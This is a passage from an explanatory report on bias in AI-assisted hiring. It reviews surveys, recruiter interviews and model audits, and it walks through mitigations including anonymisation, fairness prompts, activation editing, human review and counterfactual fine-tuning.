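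A 2024 survey of women in law found more concern about bias. Artificial Lawyer's *Bias + Inaccuracy Key Concerns With Legal AI Tools* (2024) reports that 43% had observed bias in AI and legal technology, and New Law Journal adds that 42% saw accuracy and bias as the biggest barrier to adoption. But the 43% includes women who cited "reports of biased outcomes", so it doesn't measure how many had suffered harm. According to Legal Futures' *AI “could amplify gender biases in legal profession”*, the sample was 90 women, so the 43% is about 39 people. A gender equality project and a network of female legal innovators ran the survey, and women already interested in the problem may have been more likely to answer.

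Some members of ethnic minorities expect AI to reduce discrimination in hiring. For *Americans’ views on use of AI in hiring* (2023), the American polling organisation Pew Research Center asked people who regard racial bias in hiring as a problem how wider use of AI would affect it. About half of the Black adults in this group expected an improvement. Another 20% expected the problem to get worse, compared with about one in ten Hispanic, Asian or white adults. A Pew researcher told Capital B, an American news organisation, that some respondents welcomed AI because they had suffered racial discrimination themselves. They were comparing software with the recruiters they had met, which is reasonable. However, Pew conducted the poll before employers had much experience of language models.

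Job losses may be a more familiar worry than biased models. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026) cites a 2023 report in which 53% of Black workers feared AI would displace them and 45% embraced AI tools at work. The Taylor Bennett Foundation's *Britain sees AI closing the door on young workers* (2026) concludes that the British public has not yet connected AI's disruption of work with existing inequalities, such as the concentration of minority-ethnic workers in insecure jobs.

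Little comparable research seems to exist on professionals of different faiths. Tests of models, such as the one Mohammad and Sheikh propose, can't show what Muslim professionals fear or have experienced.

### Recruiters who feel in control

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) is based on interviews with 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025. The recruiters worked in eight sectors, including technology, healthcare and publishing, and had all used generative AI in hiring. The researchers asked them to reconstruct their most recent hire, to get past general impressions.

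The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they alone controlled hiring decisions, and many described AI as help with low-level tasks, but their accounts of a working day suggest it had more influence than that. One director of recruitment said that his company made no real decisions with AI, yet his team used Google's Gemini to transcribe a hiring manager's description of a job and turn it into themes, interview questions and a scoring guide, which needed little further work. His staff once ranked candidates inappropriately because they hadn't noticed that the seventh item in a guide didn't belong there.

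Other recruiters checked even less. One didn't feel she had to double-check the applicants an AI filter rejected. Another said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved, and still felt in control because she was responsible for the outcome and the agent followed her instructions. A third passed AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

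Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring because it shapes the criteria and information that people use to make decisions. In a hypothetical case, a model drafts a scoring guide for a bookkeeping job that awards two points for unbroken employment. A recruiter then scores every CV by hand using the guide, and women who left work to raise children lose the two points. A name-swapping audit of the model would not detect this discrimination, because the model never processed an applicant's name.

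Many of the recruiters expected AI to reduce bias. The director hoped it would find good candidates that his recruiters had overlooked because of bias. A chief executive had been unwilling to hire an applicant because someone on her team knew the woman. After ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant and she did well on a take-home test, the executive hired her and concluded that it was important that ChatGPT was "not biased". One hire, even a good one, can't show whether a model treats groups equally.

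Some recruiters stopped relying on data because applicants were using AI. They described receiving many applications that matched the job description closely but from which they learned little. One treated words in bold as a warning sign, and another grew suspicious of any candidate who looked perfect. Because they trusted CVs less, some relied on gut instinct, "vibe checks" and their sense of who would fit the company's culture. They also thought employers had a reason to keep them because AI could not judge fit. One admitted that judging fit left a lot of room for her own bias.

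Earlier research supports her concern. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes a 2012 study by Rivera, in which recruiters at elite professional firms favoured candidates who shared their leisure activities, cultural references and style of presenting themselves. Such preferences put equally qualified minority applicants at a disadvantage. Suspicion of polished writing might also disadvantage people who use a model to correct their writing in a second language, though the interviews did not test this.

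Many of the 22 practitioners felt they had little choice about using AI, because managers demanded it or competitors had it. They disagreed about which tasks to give it. One distrusted it completely for screening, while a recruiter with a year's experience could think of no task she should keep from it. She was also trying to rely less on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it.

The interviews show how bias could enter a process that recruiters believe they control, but not how often it does. Surati and colleagues found 19 of their 22 participants by messaging 560 people on LinkedIn, and the other three through acquaintances and referrals. The sample includes no recruiters who avoid generative AI or work outside the United States. Three participants withheld details because of company policy. The researchers also didn't compare hiring decisions made with and without AI, so they can't tell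 whether the models or the return to gut feeling made hiring less fair.

Recruiters elsewhere may be less hopeful. *Computer says no is a huge concern among young people*, an article in the British further education newspaper FE Week, reports that fewer than one in four recruiters believe AI makes recruitment fairer, and that confidence in its ability to reduce bias fell sharply over a year. It also reports that recruiters use AI mostly for tasks such as scheduling interviews rather than for early screening.

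Even worried employers may focus on the risks to themselves. King's College London's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* (2026) describes research on how 41 technology experts, human resources professionals, AI companies and advisers talked about AI in hiring. They tended to treat fairness questions as legal and reputational risks to manage. An employer that thinks this way has little reason to look for a bias that no applicant could detect.

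An employer shouldn't rely on a chatbot to decide whether to use AI in hiring. In *BiasLab* (2026), a study of models' opinions on workplace questions, the models uniformly preferred AI-assisted hiring.

### What users notice in a model's writing

In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) studied how people react to ChatGPT's stories about characters of different genders. Between February and September 2024, they interviewed nine non-binary or transgender people, eight women and eight men. Each participant read stories written by the free version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 at the time) about buying a car, going through college, having an experience or applying for jobs. The main character was a man, a woman, a non-binary person or simply "a person". Participants saw all four versions of the job story, which many people would never normally see side by side.

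Of the 25 participants, 23 already knew of some bias in ChatGPT, though a few had only heard about it from friends or the internet. Several examples concerned work. ChatGPT had called male leaders "Mr. President" but called one participant's mother, also a president, "Miss". When another participant asked about chief executives, it associated the women with grace and a "beautiful dress" and the men with leadership. It also kept replacing a third participant's androgynous name with women's names.

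Reactions to the stories varied with the reader's gender. Non-binary and transgender participants often found the stories about non-binary characters condescending, and one objected that the job story reduced the applicant to a struggle over gender. Women disliked the hesitant, emotional female characters. Men noticed some stereotypes but found fewer problems. The researchers' count supports part of the criticism. In 40 stories about men, the characters' difficulties mostly concerned work, while in 40 about non-binary people they often concerned identity, with 13 mentions of misgendering.

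Men trusted ChatGPT most, to perform well and to behave ethically. Non-binary and transgender participants trusted its performance more than women did, but trusted its ethics about as little. Trust was higher among people with more experience of AI and lower among those who knew more about ChatGPT's biases. Average trust fell after the interview, mainly among people with a medium knowledge of these biases. Those who knew very little or a great deal barely changed their ratings. The researchers suggest that the questions made the middle group think harder about bias, though participants may also have sensed what the interviewers were interested in.

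These results come from small groups of mostly young people, recruited largely through universities and social media. They read fixed examples from one model that is now old, so their reactions can't show how experienced professionals regard current models. The results do suggest that comparing examples makes stereotypes easier to notice. A non-binary jobseeker who asked for one story at home would have no other version to compare it with.

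### Whether people blame the training data

People who know something about AI often start with the data when they explain its bias. *Wanted* (Di Bonaventura, Nwachukwu and Stoica, 2025) reports answers from 18 women and one man at a June 2024 workshop, part of a conference for women in computing. Asked which stage of building a language model matters most for reducing gender bias, all 19 chose data curation, and one gave the reason as "Crap In, Crap Out". Four also chose evaluation and one chose model development.

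The unanimity carries less weight because the participants had just heard a talk on how bias enters models, which began with data collection. Thirteen rated themselves novices or advanced beginners, and none claimed to be an expert. The group included only one man, so the study can't show whether women and men judge the problem differently.

The participants disagreed more about how to test a model for bias and how to report it. Twelve wanted tests of both the model's internal associations and its behaviour in use, six preferred tests of behaviour alone, and one preferred internal tests. When asked how they would like to learn of a bias, eight wanted to see it visually, for instance through examples, and seven wanted benchmark scores. Only two asked for a caution alert, so a standard warning label would not satisfy most participants.

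People with more experience of building AI named more causes. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, reports interviews with nine AI practitioners, although its table lists ten. They blamed historical data, commercial pressure and developers' own blind spots. One consultant said an image generator kept producing the same look even when the prompt asked for diversity. Another said ethical checks came second to delivery dates. A data scientist said staff could point out a bias and still have to deliver the product. One participant, by contrast, had seen a company build ethics checks into its ordinary project work.

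These practitioners discussed AI in general, not only language models. Malone-Gawu found some of them through referrals and interpreted their answers using theories of social hierarchy and human reasoning, which may have made those themes more prominent.

Professional publications also raise concerns about training data. The Association for Business Psychology's *What Business Psychologists Need to Know When Working with LLMs* (2026) links poorer advice for women, ethnic minorities and non-native English speakers to biased or unrepresentative training data. *Judicial use of AI*, in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, asks whether online abuse of women might affect AI tools in the justice system. It notes that guidance from October 2025 tells British judges to "be aware of bias". Both articles give advice or opinion, and neither measures how many people in the profession agree.

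Practitioners don't necessarily want a specialised model. The business psychologists' association recommends testing models for the particular field, with results broken down by gender, ethnicity and language. Participants in Gaba and colleagues' interviews commonly asked for more diverse training data, including first-hand accounts from gender minorities. When the researchers asked about using ChatGPT to help with a medical diagnosis, 17 of the 25 participants were reluctant, and two said they might trust a model trained specifically on medical data. Their main worry about this use was accuracy.

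Some professionals avoid language models. Schroeder, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research*, interviewed 20 researchers, most of them doctoral students, in mid-2024. Fourteen were experimenting with language models for collecting or analysing data. Others abstained because of concerns that included bias, ethics and poor performance, so their abstention can't show how much bias in particular mattered.

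### Where the worries and the tests disagree

The fear that a current model will reject someone because of their name seems exaggerated for most large models, since audits from 2025 and 2026 found small average gaps or none. The fear persists partly because people still cite older findings. *BiasLab*, from January 2026, cites the 2024 study in which embedding models favoured white names, and describes that study's 85% as a share of "cases", when it was a share of statistical tests. Applicants have more reason to worry if an employer uses a small or old model, or asks a model to choose between two finalists. Rozado's experiment also gives some support to the fear of bias against men in such forced choices, because the models chose the woman more often.

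Recruiters who expect AI to reduce bias are partly right. Large American employers were less likely to reply to applicants with distinctively Black names, and many current models do not penalise those names when scoring otherwise matching CVs. A recruiter who distrusts CVs and returns to judging "fit" may be replacing a fairly even-handed method with one that has a worse record of bias.

Recruiters seem to worry too little about the work they regard as minor, such as the scoring guides, questions and interview summaries that models write. Most audits test scores and decisions, so there is far less evidence on whether these texts put any group at a disadvantage. Recruiters' confidence in them is no better supported than an applicant's suspicion would be. Random variation also deserves more concern, because a recruiter who advances an AI agent's choices without reviewing them may be relying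 on scores that change from run to run, as GPT-6 Luna's did.

Age and pay also get less attention than the measurements warrant. The interviews and surveys above mostly concern gender, race or bias in general, but the most consistent change Bone and colleagues found after post-training was a larger penalty for older applicants. Keita and colleagues found higher pay estimates for men's CVs in every model they tested, and newer chatbots recommended higher salary targets to men. A woman who asks one of these chatbots what salary to request doesn't see what it would tell a man, so she is unlikely to report the difference.

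Lawyers who consider fabricated output a greater risk than bias may not be complacent about bias, since an invented precedent can damage any client's case. But the two problems can overlap. If a model understates a woman's experience in her professional profile, the profile is both inaccurate and biased, and fact-checking it would catch the mistake even if nobody was looking for discrimination.

People who blame training data have good evidence that skewed text can cause bias, including the experiment in which researchers swapped pronouns in the text and retrained a model. But post-training, the prompt and the form of the question also change the result. Employers can't rewrite the corpus behind a commercial model, but they can change the questions they ask it and check how they use the answers.

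## Reducing bias without retraining the model

An employer screening CVs with another company's model can intervene at four points. It can remove identity cues from the CV before the model processes it, add an instruction to the prompt, alter the model's internal calculations while it runs, or have a person review the result. Altering the calculations requires a copy of the model's parameters, so an employer can do it with a downloadable model but not with ChatGPT.

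### Hiding identity cues

Software can remove names, photographs and pronouns from an application before the model receives it. Other details can still reveal the applicant's group, as the Texas teaching applications showed.

Suppose Aisha Rahman applies for a finance manager job, and the employer's software deletes her name and pronouns from her application. The table shows four lines that remain.

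| Line on the CV | What it may suggest | What the employer loses by deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Noor Girls' School, Bradford: three A-levels | A woman, probably Muslim | Her exam results |
| Treasurer, university Islamic Society | A Muslim | Two years' practice at running a budget |
| Fluent in English and Urdu | Family from Pakistan or India | A skill that some clients need |
| Career break, 2019–2021 | A mother | How recent her experience is |

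Rewriting the four lines would hide less of her identity than deleting them, but it would keep more of what makes her worth hiring, including some of the best reasons. For example, "Treasurer of a student society with 300 members" keeps the experience and leaves out her faith, and "nine years in accounts" can replace the dates. An employer that needs an Urdu speaker can't hide that she speaks Urdu.

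In *BiasLab*, the answers of ten models consistently favoured the view that applicants with employment gaps are equally capable. A career break might therefore not count against a woman applying for a job, but the opinions a model states are a poor guide to how it scores applicants.

Several weak cues can together identify an applicant's group even if none does so alone. Suppose three hobbies are each twice as common among men as among women, and people take them up independently. In a pool with equal numbers of men and women, one of these hobbies makes the odds 2 to 1 that an applicant is a man, and all three together make them 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

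*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) lists postcodes, universities and language use as common proxies. It also describes an experimental recruiting tool, not a modern language model, that Amazon trained on ten years of CVs it had received. The tool learned to penalise the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to mark down graduates of two all-women colleges.

Current language models can pick up proxies too. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote a nameless CV for each of 100 jobs in Singapore. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of a Chinese, Malay, Indian or white man or woman. They tested the resulting 4,000 versions on 18 models. All versions for a given job had the same qualifications.

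The models could identify the intended groups almost perfectly, as measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a classifier produces few false positives and few false negatives. With languages as the only clue, Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 on ethnicity but only 0.47 on gender. Its gender score rose to 0.77 when the CVs also listed activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. The researchers always removed languages last, so the test doesn't show whether deleting them alone would hide ethnicity. A line about volunteering at a mosque would probably still suggest that an applicant is Malay.

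The added details also affected the results. When the models scored each CV separately, Chinese men ranked highest on average and Malay women lowest. The best-treated group reached the top score for a job about 6 percentage points more often than the worst-treated group. Some details may have been relevant, since a robotics club could interest an engineering firm. But when a separate test changed only the stated language, the Chinese version won most often in all four models tested, although no advertisement required a particular language. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, so the effects of ordinary CVs are probably smaller.

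A CV's wording can reveal gender even without identifying details. For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), researchers had language models write German CVs, then removed identifying details and replaced gendered words with neutral ones. Gender was still easy to infer from the CVs written by every family of models, while the difference between German and Turkish applicants was barely detectable. The revealing words included neutral ones such as "Fachkraft" (skilled worker). A woman who asks a model to write her CV could therefore get wording that reveals her gender even after an employer has removed her name.

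Removing too much information from CVs can make it harder for a model to distinguish strong applicants from weak ones. Webster audited eight widely used AI platforms and found that several of those that seemed relatively unbiased couldn't distinguish relevant experience from irrelevant experience. An employer that removes a lot of information from CVs should therefore check that strong applicants still score higher than weak ones.

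### Instructions to be fair

Any employer can, at almost no cost, add an instruction to the prompt telling the model to be fair and disregard identity cues. The cues themselves remain in the prompt.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, the 2026 paper that found models were more likely to recommend hiring women but tended to recommend lower pay for them, tested two additions to the prompt. One asked the model to explain its answer. The other told it to uphold company values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. The researchers used 120 real CVs and seven models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. They indicated gender with either a gendered first name or a neutral name followed by pronouns.

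Neither addition consistently reduced the differences between genders, and in some cases the differences grew. Both worked best on pay. When pronouns indicated gender, adding the diversity statement turned a non-significant difference in GPT-3.5's hiring decisions into a highly significant one. The threefold preference for women, the largest in the study, also appeared with one of the two additions. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

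The diversity statement was a poor test of fairness instructions in general, because the word "diversity" could itself lead a model to favour women. The paper also measures bias by statistical significance instead of the size of the gap.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested newer models with four instructions that were more carefully worded. The shortest was a reminder of the law. Another warned the model not to discriminate for or against disadvantaged groups. The models read 111 real CVs from information technology, with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and decided whether to interview each applicant.

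With a short, generic prompt, the gaps were no more than about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, locations and text about its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Averaged over the four instructions, the gaps reached 12 points. Every gap favoured Black applicants over white ones or women over men.

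Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning removed the gap in the commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could find that an instruction works, then undo its effect by editing the advertisement.

It is unclear why the gaps run in this direction. The researchers deleted the passages on Meta's page that praised diverse backgrounds, but the gaps stayed about the same size. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that the racial and gender gaps were correlated across the models it tested, and suggests on that basis that post-training shifts models towards Black and female applicants together. In its published figures, however, the correlation disappears when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded.

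Karvonen and Marks averaged only results from prompts with an anti-bias instruction, so their averages show that a gap remained but not whether the instruction narrowed it. Their prompts also lacked a detailed job description. *Minimal But Conditional*, the July 2026 audit that added culture-fit language, found only very small effects, so newer models may be less sensitive to context.

Asking a model for reasons doesn't reliably expose bias. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the applicant's identity changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. It accepted one CV under the name Tamika Williams, citing transferable skills from government work, but rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker, partly citing a lack of experience at a modern technology company. When Tan and colleagues asked their 18 models for brief reasons, some became less biased and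 others more so, and the average gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups rose slightly.

### Changing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove information about race and gender from inside the model, after it receives the text and before it answers. Their method doesn't change the model's parameters or require further training.

A model processes text in successive layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Changing an applicant in the text from a man to a woman tends to shift these numbers in a similar way across many different texts. Because the shift is similar each time, researchers can treat it as a direction, like north on a map.

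Karvonen and Marks found the direction for race in three steps and then applied it to CVs:

1. They ran the model on invented scenarios about Black and white people and averaged the activations for each group, giving *r*₁ and *r*₂.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its usual variation *σ*, and scaled the result to a length of 1. This is the direction *u*.
3. They measured how far along *u* each group's average lay and took the midpoint, *b*.
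4. While the model processed a real CV, they moved every activation *v* to the midpoint.

In symbols, with a tiny constant left out:

*u* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) ÷ *σ*, scaled to length 1

*b* = (*r*₁·*u* + *r*₂·*u*) ÷ 2

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

The dot product *v*·*u* multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. It measures how far *v* lies along *u*. The researchers found a direction for gender in the same way and corrected for both directions at every token and layer.

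Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Let *u* be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the two group averages lie at 5 and 1 along *u*, so their midpoint, *b*, is 3. A CV under a Black man's name produces the activation (4, 2). Its position along *u* is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, which is 1 above the midpoint, so we subtract *u* once and get (3.4, 1.2). The same CV under a white man's name produces (2.8, 0.4). Its position is 2, which is 1 below the midpoint, so we add *u* once and also get (3.4, 1.2). The model then continues with identical numbers for both men. In practice the match is less exact, because one direction doesn't capture everything a model has learned about race.

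The researchers tested the method on four open models. It usually reduced the gaps that had appeared with realistic prompts to below 1 point, and always to below 2.5. The method also worked when the CVs had no names but mentioned an alumni network. The models had favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges differ in more than race, but using a direction derived from explicit signs of race reduced the gap, which suggests that race was part of the cause.

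The table shows the side effects of the edit. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and the other columns give the share of applicants each model chose to interview, before and after the edit.

| Model | MMLU score | Interviews, short prompt | Interviews, realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
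| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Three of the models lost little on MMLU, but Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7 points. A simpler version of the edit, which set the position along *u* to zero, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the change in interview rates under realistic prompts mainly to the removal of bias. Removing bias can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma 3 12B's interview rate. Even if the model's racial and gender gaps had both been 12 points, raising everyone to the rate for Black women would have added only about 12 points. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general, so an employer would need to recheck its cut-off and the quality of its shortlist.

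The experiment covered only Black and white applicants and men and women, so it gives no evidence on faith. The edit also targets unequal treatment, so it may not remove rules that disadvantage a group indirectly. For example, an edited model could still mark down every career break.

### Human review

Many employers rely on a human to review the model's score or shortlist as the last step. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they didn't reject anyone without human review. This reliance is consistent with Surati and colleagues' finding that recruiters feel they control the decision.

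The argument that a human in the loop removes bias depends on three premises:

1. The reviewer sees the evidence.
2. The reviewer notices the bias.
3. The reviewer is free to overrule the model, and does so.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), tested how far people follow biased recommendations. They recruited 528 people online in the United States and gave each of them up to four hiring tasks. Participants had four minutes per task to read a job description and five CVs and choose three applicants to interview. Four of the applicants were equally qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Hispanic or Asian. The fifth applicant was unqualified and helped to disguise the purpose of the study.

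Participants did the first task without recommendations. In the others, they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system but were set by the researchers. Some were balanced, and some recommended only people of one race. Others were moderately biased, either at a rate taken from the three embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan audited in 2024 or at the same rate in the opposite direction.

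Participants chose three people, and the researchers discarded any result that included the unqualified applicant. Each remaining choice therefore included either both white men or both of the other two qualified applicants. The table shows how often the recommendations and the participants favoured the white men for eight well-paid occupations.

| Type of recommendation | Recommendations favouring white men | Choices favouring white men |
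|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white men | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white men | 26% | 25% |
| Only white men | 100% | 90% |
| No white men | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed almost no preference of their own, but when they saw moderately biased recommendations, they reproduced the bias almost exactly. They resisted slightly when the recommendations were completely one-sided. The pattern was broadly similar for eight low-paid occupations. The moderate bias was much larger than the gaps found in most audits of current models, so the percentages don't predict what would happen with those models.

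The first premise held in this experiment because participants could read every CV. It often fails at work, because a recruiter who sees only the CVs that passed a filter can't find the good applicants it rejected. Even a recruiter with every CV can't see what score a person would have received under another name, and the model's explanation is unlikely to help, as Claude Sonnet 4's 63 changed decisions showed.

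The second premise is the weakest. Each participant saw a given type of recommendation only once. Moderate bias is a pattern across many decisions, so a single shortlist with more white men than Black men can't establish it. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor still followed them to a considerable extent in some conditions. Those who took an implicit association test before choosing seemed to make choices that were about 13% less stereotyped, but none of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

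Participants were free to overrule the recommendations but mostly didn't. The four main applicants were equally good, so following the recommendation was a sensible way to break a tie. The experiment therefore can't show how often people would follow a biased recommendation when another applicant was clearly better. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience, and their choices had no consequences.

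Professionals can be more willing to overrule an AI system without being better at spotting its bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI system. The staff evidently felt free to overrule the advice, since they followed it in only 55% of cases, but they followed biased advice as often as fair advice.

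The argument also depends on a fourth premise, that the reviewer is less biased than the model. EU Policy Lab (2025), an account of the same experiment, reports that the fair system reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it. Some of the remaining bias must have come from the people who made the decisions.

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a commentary on the résumé experiment, concludes that policies requiring a human in the loop are inadequate. Evidence from real recruiters is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 people by matching CVs to the advertisement. Recruiters could check this list and then search for more people, or ignore it and do all the searching themselves.

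The table gives the impact ratio for women.

| How people were selected | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations, without review | 0.70 |
| Recruiters' picks from the software's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters' own searches, ignoring the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters' own searches, after checking the list | 0.88 |
| All picks by recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |

The software's results were closer to equality after recruiters reviewed them, and closest when recruiters checked the list and then did their own search. Jobindex had hidden names, photographs and gender from recruiters since 2021, so they can't have corrected the imbalance simply by counting women.

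The comparison has weaknesses. Recruiters decided when to use the list, so the rows may cover different kinds of vacancies. The ratios compare men and women across all available CVs and are not adjusted for differences in qualifications or in the jobs they wanted. The software was a specialised matching program, and one of the two researchers works for Jobindex.

Still, the recruiters' working conditions may explain the better result. They viewed an average of 106 CVs per vacancy and could search a database of more than 180,000, whereas Wilson and colleagues' participants had five CVs and four minutes. An employer could partly recreate these conditions by having reviewers assess some applicants, including rejected ones, before seeing any scores.

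Someone also has to compare selection rates across hundreds of decisions, which requires data on which groups applicants belong to. When Jobindex hid gender from its recruiters, it also stopped asking new jobseekers for it, and Kaya and Bogers had to infer many people's gender from their first names. An employer can avoid having to guess by collecting the information separately and keeping it from whoever makes the decision.

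## Fine-tuned and purpose-built models

An employer that distrusts a general model can look for one trained for the job. But suppliers sell several quite different products as specialised, and some of them contain everything a general model learned from the web.

### Four products sold as specialised

| Product | What the supplier does | Does it carry the general corpus? |
|---|---|---|
| General model with special instructions | Adds a long prompt, and perhaps the employer's documents | Yes |
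| Fine-tuned general model | Trains an existing model further on CVs, advertisements or example decisions | Yes, with changes on top |
| Language model pretrained on a field's text | Trains a new model from the start on, say, legal documents | No, unless the supplier mixed in web text or began with a general model |
| Task model | Trains a program to produce one kind of result, such as a match score | No, unless part of it learned from general text |

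Special instructions don't change the model's parameters. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that a pretrained model's biases carried over when prompts adapted it to a task, and that even the best debiasing instructions didn't reliably prevent this.

Buyers can't always tell whether they have a task model or a general one. JEV, the program with stable CV scores that Ul Haq and colleagues compared with two GPT-6 models, belongs to a new class called decision models, which look like task models because they return probabilities instead of text. *Typed Decision Models*, a review by Tang and Zheng (September 2026), describes how eight openly available ones work. Five are built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of general language models. One of those five, SemIf-4B, has had no further training and reads off the probabilities that Qwen gives to the option letters.

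TypeSafe, which makes JEV, says it is "neither small nor an LLM" but has not published its design or training data, so employers can't know whether JEV was trained on a general corpus. Two employers that buy differently named products may also be using the same base model, and so risk rejecting the same applicants.

In *OccuQuest*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce a different kind of bias. They used "occupational bias" to mean that chatbots knew a lot about some jobs and little about others. In two popular sets of example answers, over 15% of the material concerned information technology and less than 0.8% concerned facilities work. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 149,000 questions and answers covering 1,013 occupations, and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on most of them. On real questions from the website Quora, GPT-4 rated the new model's answers above those of WizardLM,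 another fine-tuned LLaMA, 86.4% of the time.

OccuQuest could help a welder get a better answer about a faulty joint. It wasn't designed to make the model treat male and female welders alike, and it may have passed on any assumptions about them in ChatGPT's 2023 output.

### Fine-tuning against bias, step by step

The usual way to fine-tune a model against bias is counterfactual data augmentation, often with an added penalty. Suppose a recruitment firm has several thousand old CVs, each with a decision the firm considers correct.

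1. The firm copies every CV and swaps the identity cues in the copy. Emily becomes James, "she" becomes "he", and the women's rugby club becomes the men's.
2. It gives each copy the same decision as the original.
3. It trains the model on both versions.
4. During training, it adds a penalty whenever the model's answers to the two versions differ.

Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the right decision on the original, and *p*′ the probability it gives on the copy. One simple form of the total error for the pair is

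−log *p* − log *p*′ + λ(*p* − *p*′)²

where λ is a number that sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the model gives the right decision 70% for James and 60% for Emily. Without the penalty, the error is 0.868. At 65% for both it would be 0.862, so there is little pressure to close the gap. With λ set to 10, the penalty adds 0.1 to the unequal pair and nothing to the equal one. The penalty can't do the job alone, because it is also zero if the model gives both applicants 5%.

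Swapping gendered or religious terms to reduce bias can be difficult. "Her" sometimes becomes "his" and sometimes "him", and "maternity leave" has no exact male equivalent. A developer can replace "mosque" with "church", but experience of collecting zakat has no obvious Christian counterpart.

The method also relies on the original decisions being fair. If the firm's recruiters wrongly rejected Emily, both copies are labelled "reject". The model learns to ignore her name, but it may also learn to reject people with career breaks like hers, who are more often women.

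Fine-tuning can also target an outcome. For *Foundation Models at Work*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to rewrite job advertisements. A simulated recruitment site matched each new advertisement with candidates, and further training rewarded wording that brought the candidates' mix of genders and locations closer to a target. This approach can widen the pool of applicants, but it doesn't change how another model scores them.

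### What fine-tuning has achieved

In *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models*, Kazi, Inani and colleagues (2025) combined data augmentation with fine-tuning and reported gains of up to 20%. They augmented the data by paraphrasing, without swapping identities. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and two older, smaller models on questions made from StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs, the two collections of stereotyped sentences used in the checkpoint study. They then tested each model on the collection it hadn't been trained on to see whether the gains carried over.

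The table shows how often GPT-3.5 chose the stereotyped answer when the question didn't mention stereotypes. In the last column, paraphrases replaced the original training sentences.

| Tested on | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on the other collection | Fine-tuned on paraphrases of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, gender | 48% | 41% | 51% |
| StereoSet, race | 41% | 12% | 21% |
| StereoSet, religion | 37% | 16% | 23% |
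| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 21% | 43% | 45% |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 36% | 36% | 35% |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 39% | 36% | 30% |

In one study, fine-tuning on CrowS-Pairs cut racial and religious stereotypes on StereoSet by more than half, but fine-tuning on StereoSet doubled gender stereotypes on CrowS-Pairs. Paraphrasing made the result worse in four of the six rows, so the study gives little support to paraphrasing as a form of augmentation.

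The training sets had only 20 examples for each type of bias from StereoSet and eight from CrowS-Pairs. A low score doesn't necessarily mean a model is balanced, because StereoSet also offers an irrelevant answer. In one test, the older model BERT chose the irrelevant answer 74% of the time, which made it look almost free of stereotypes.

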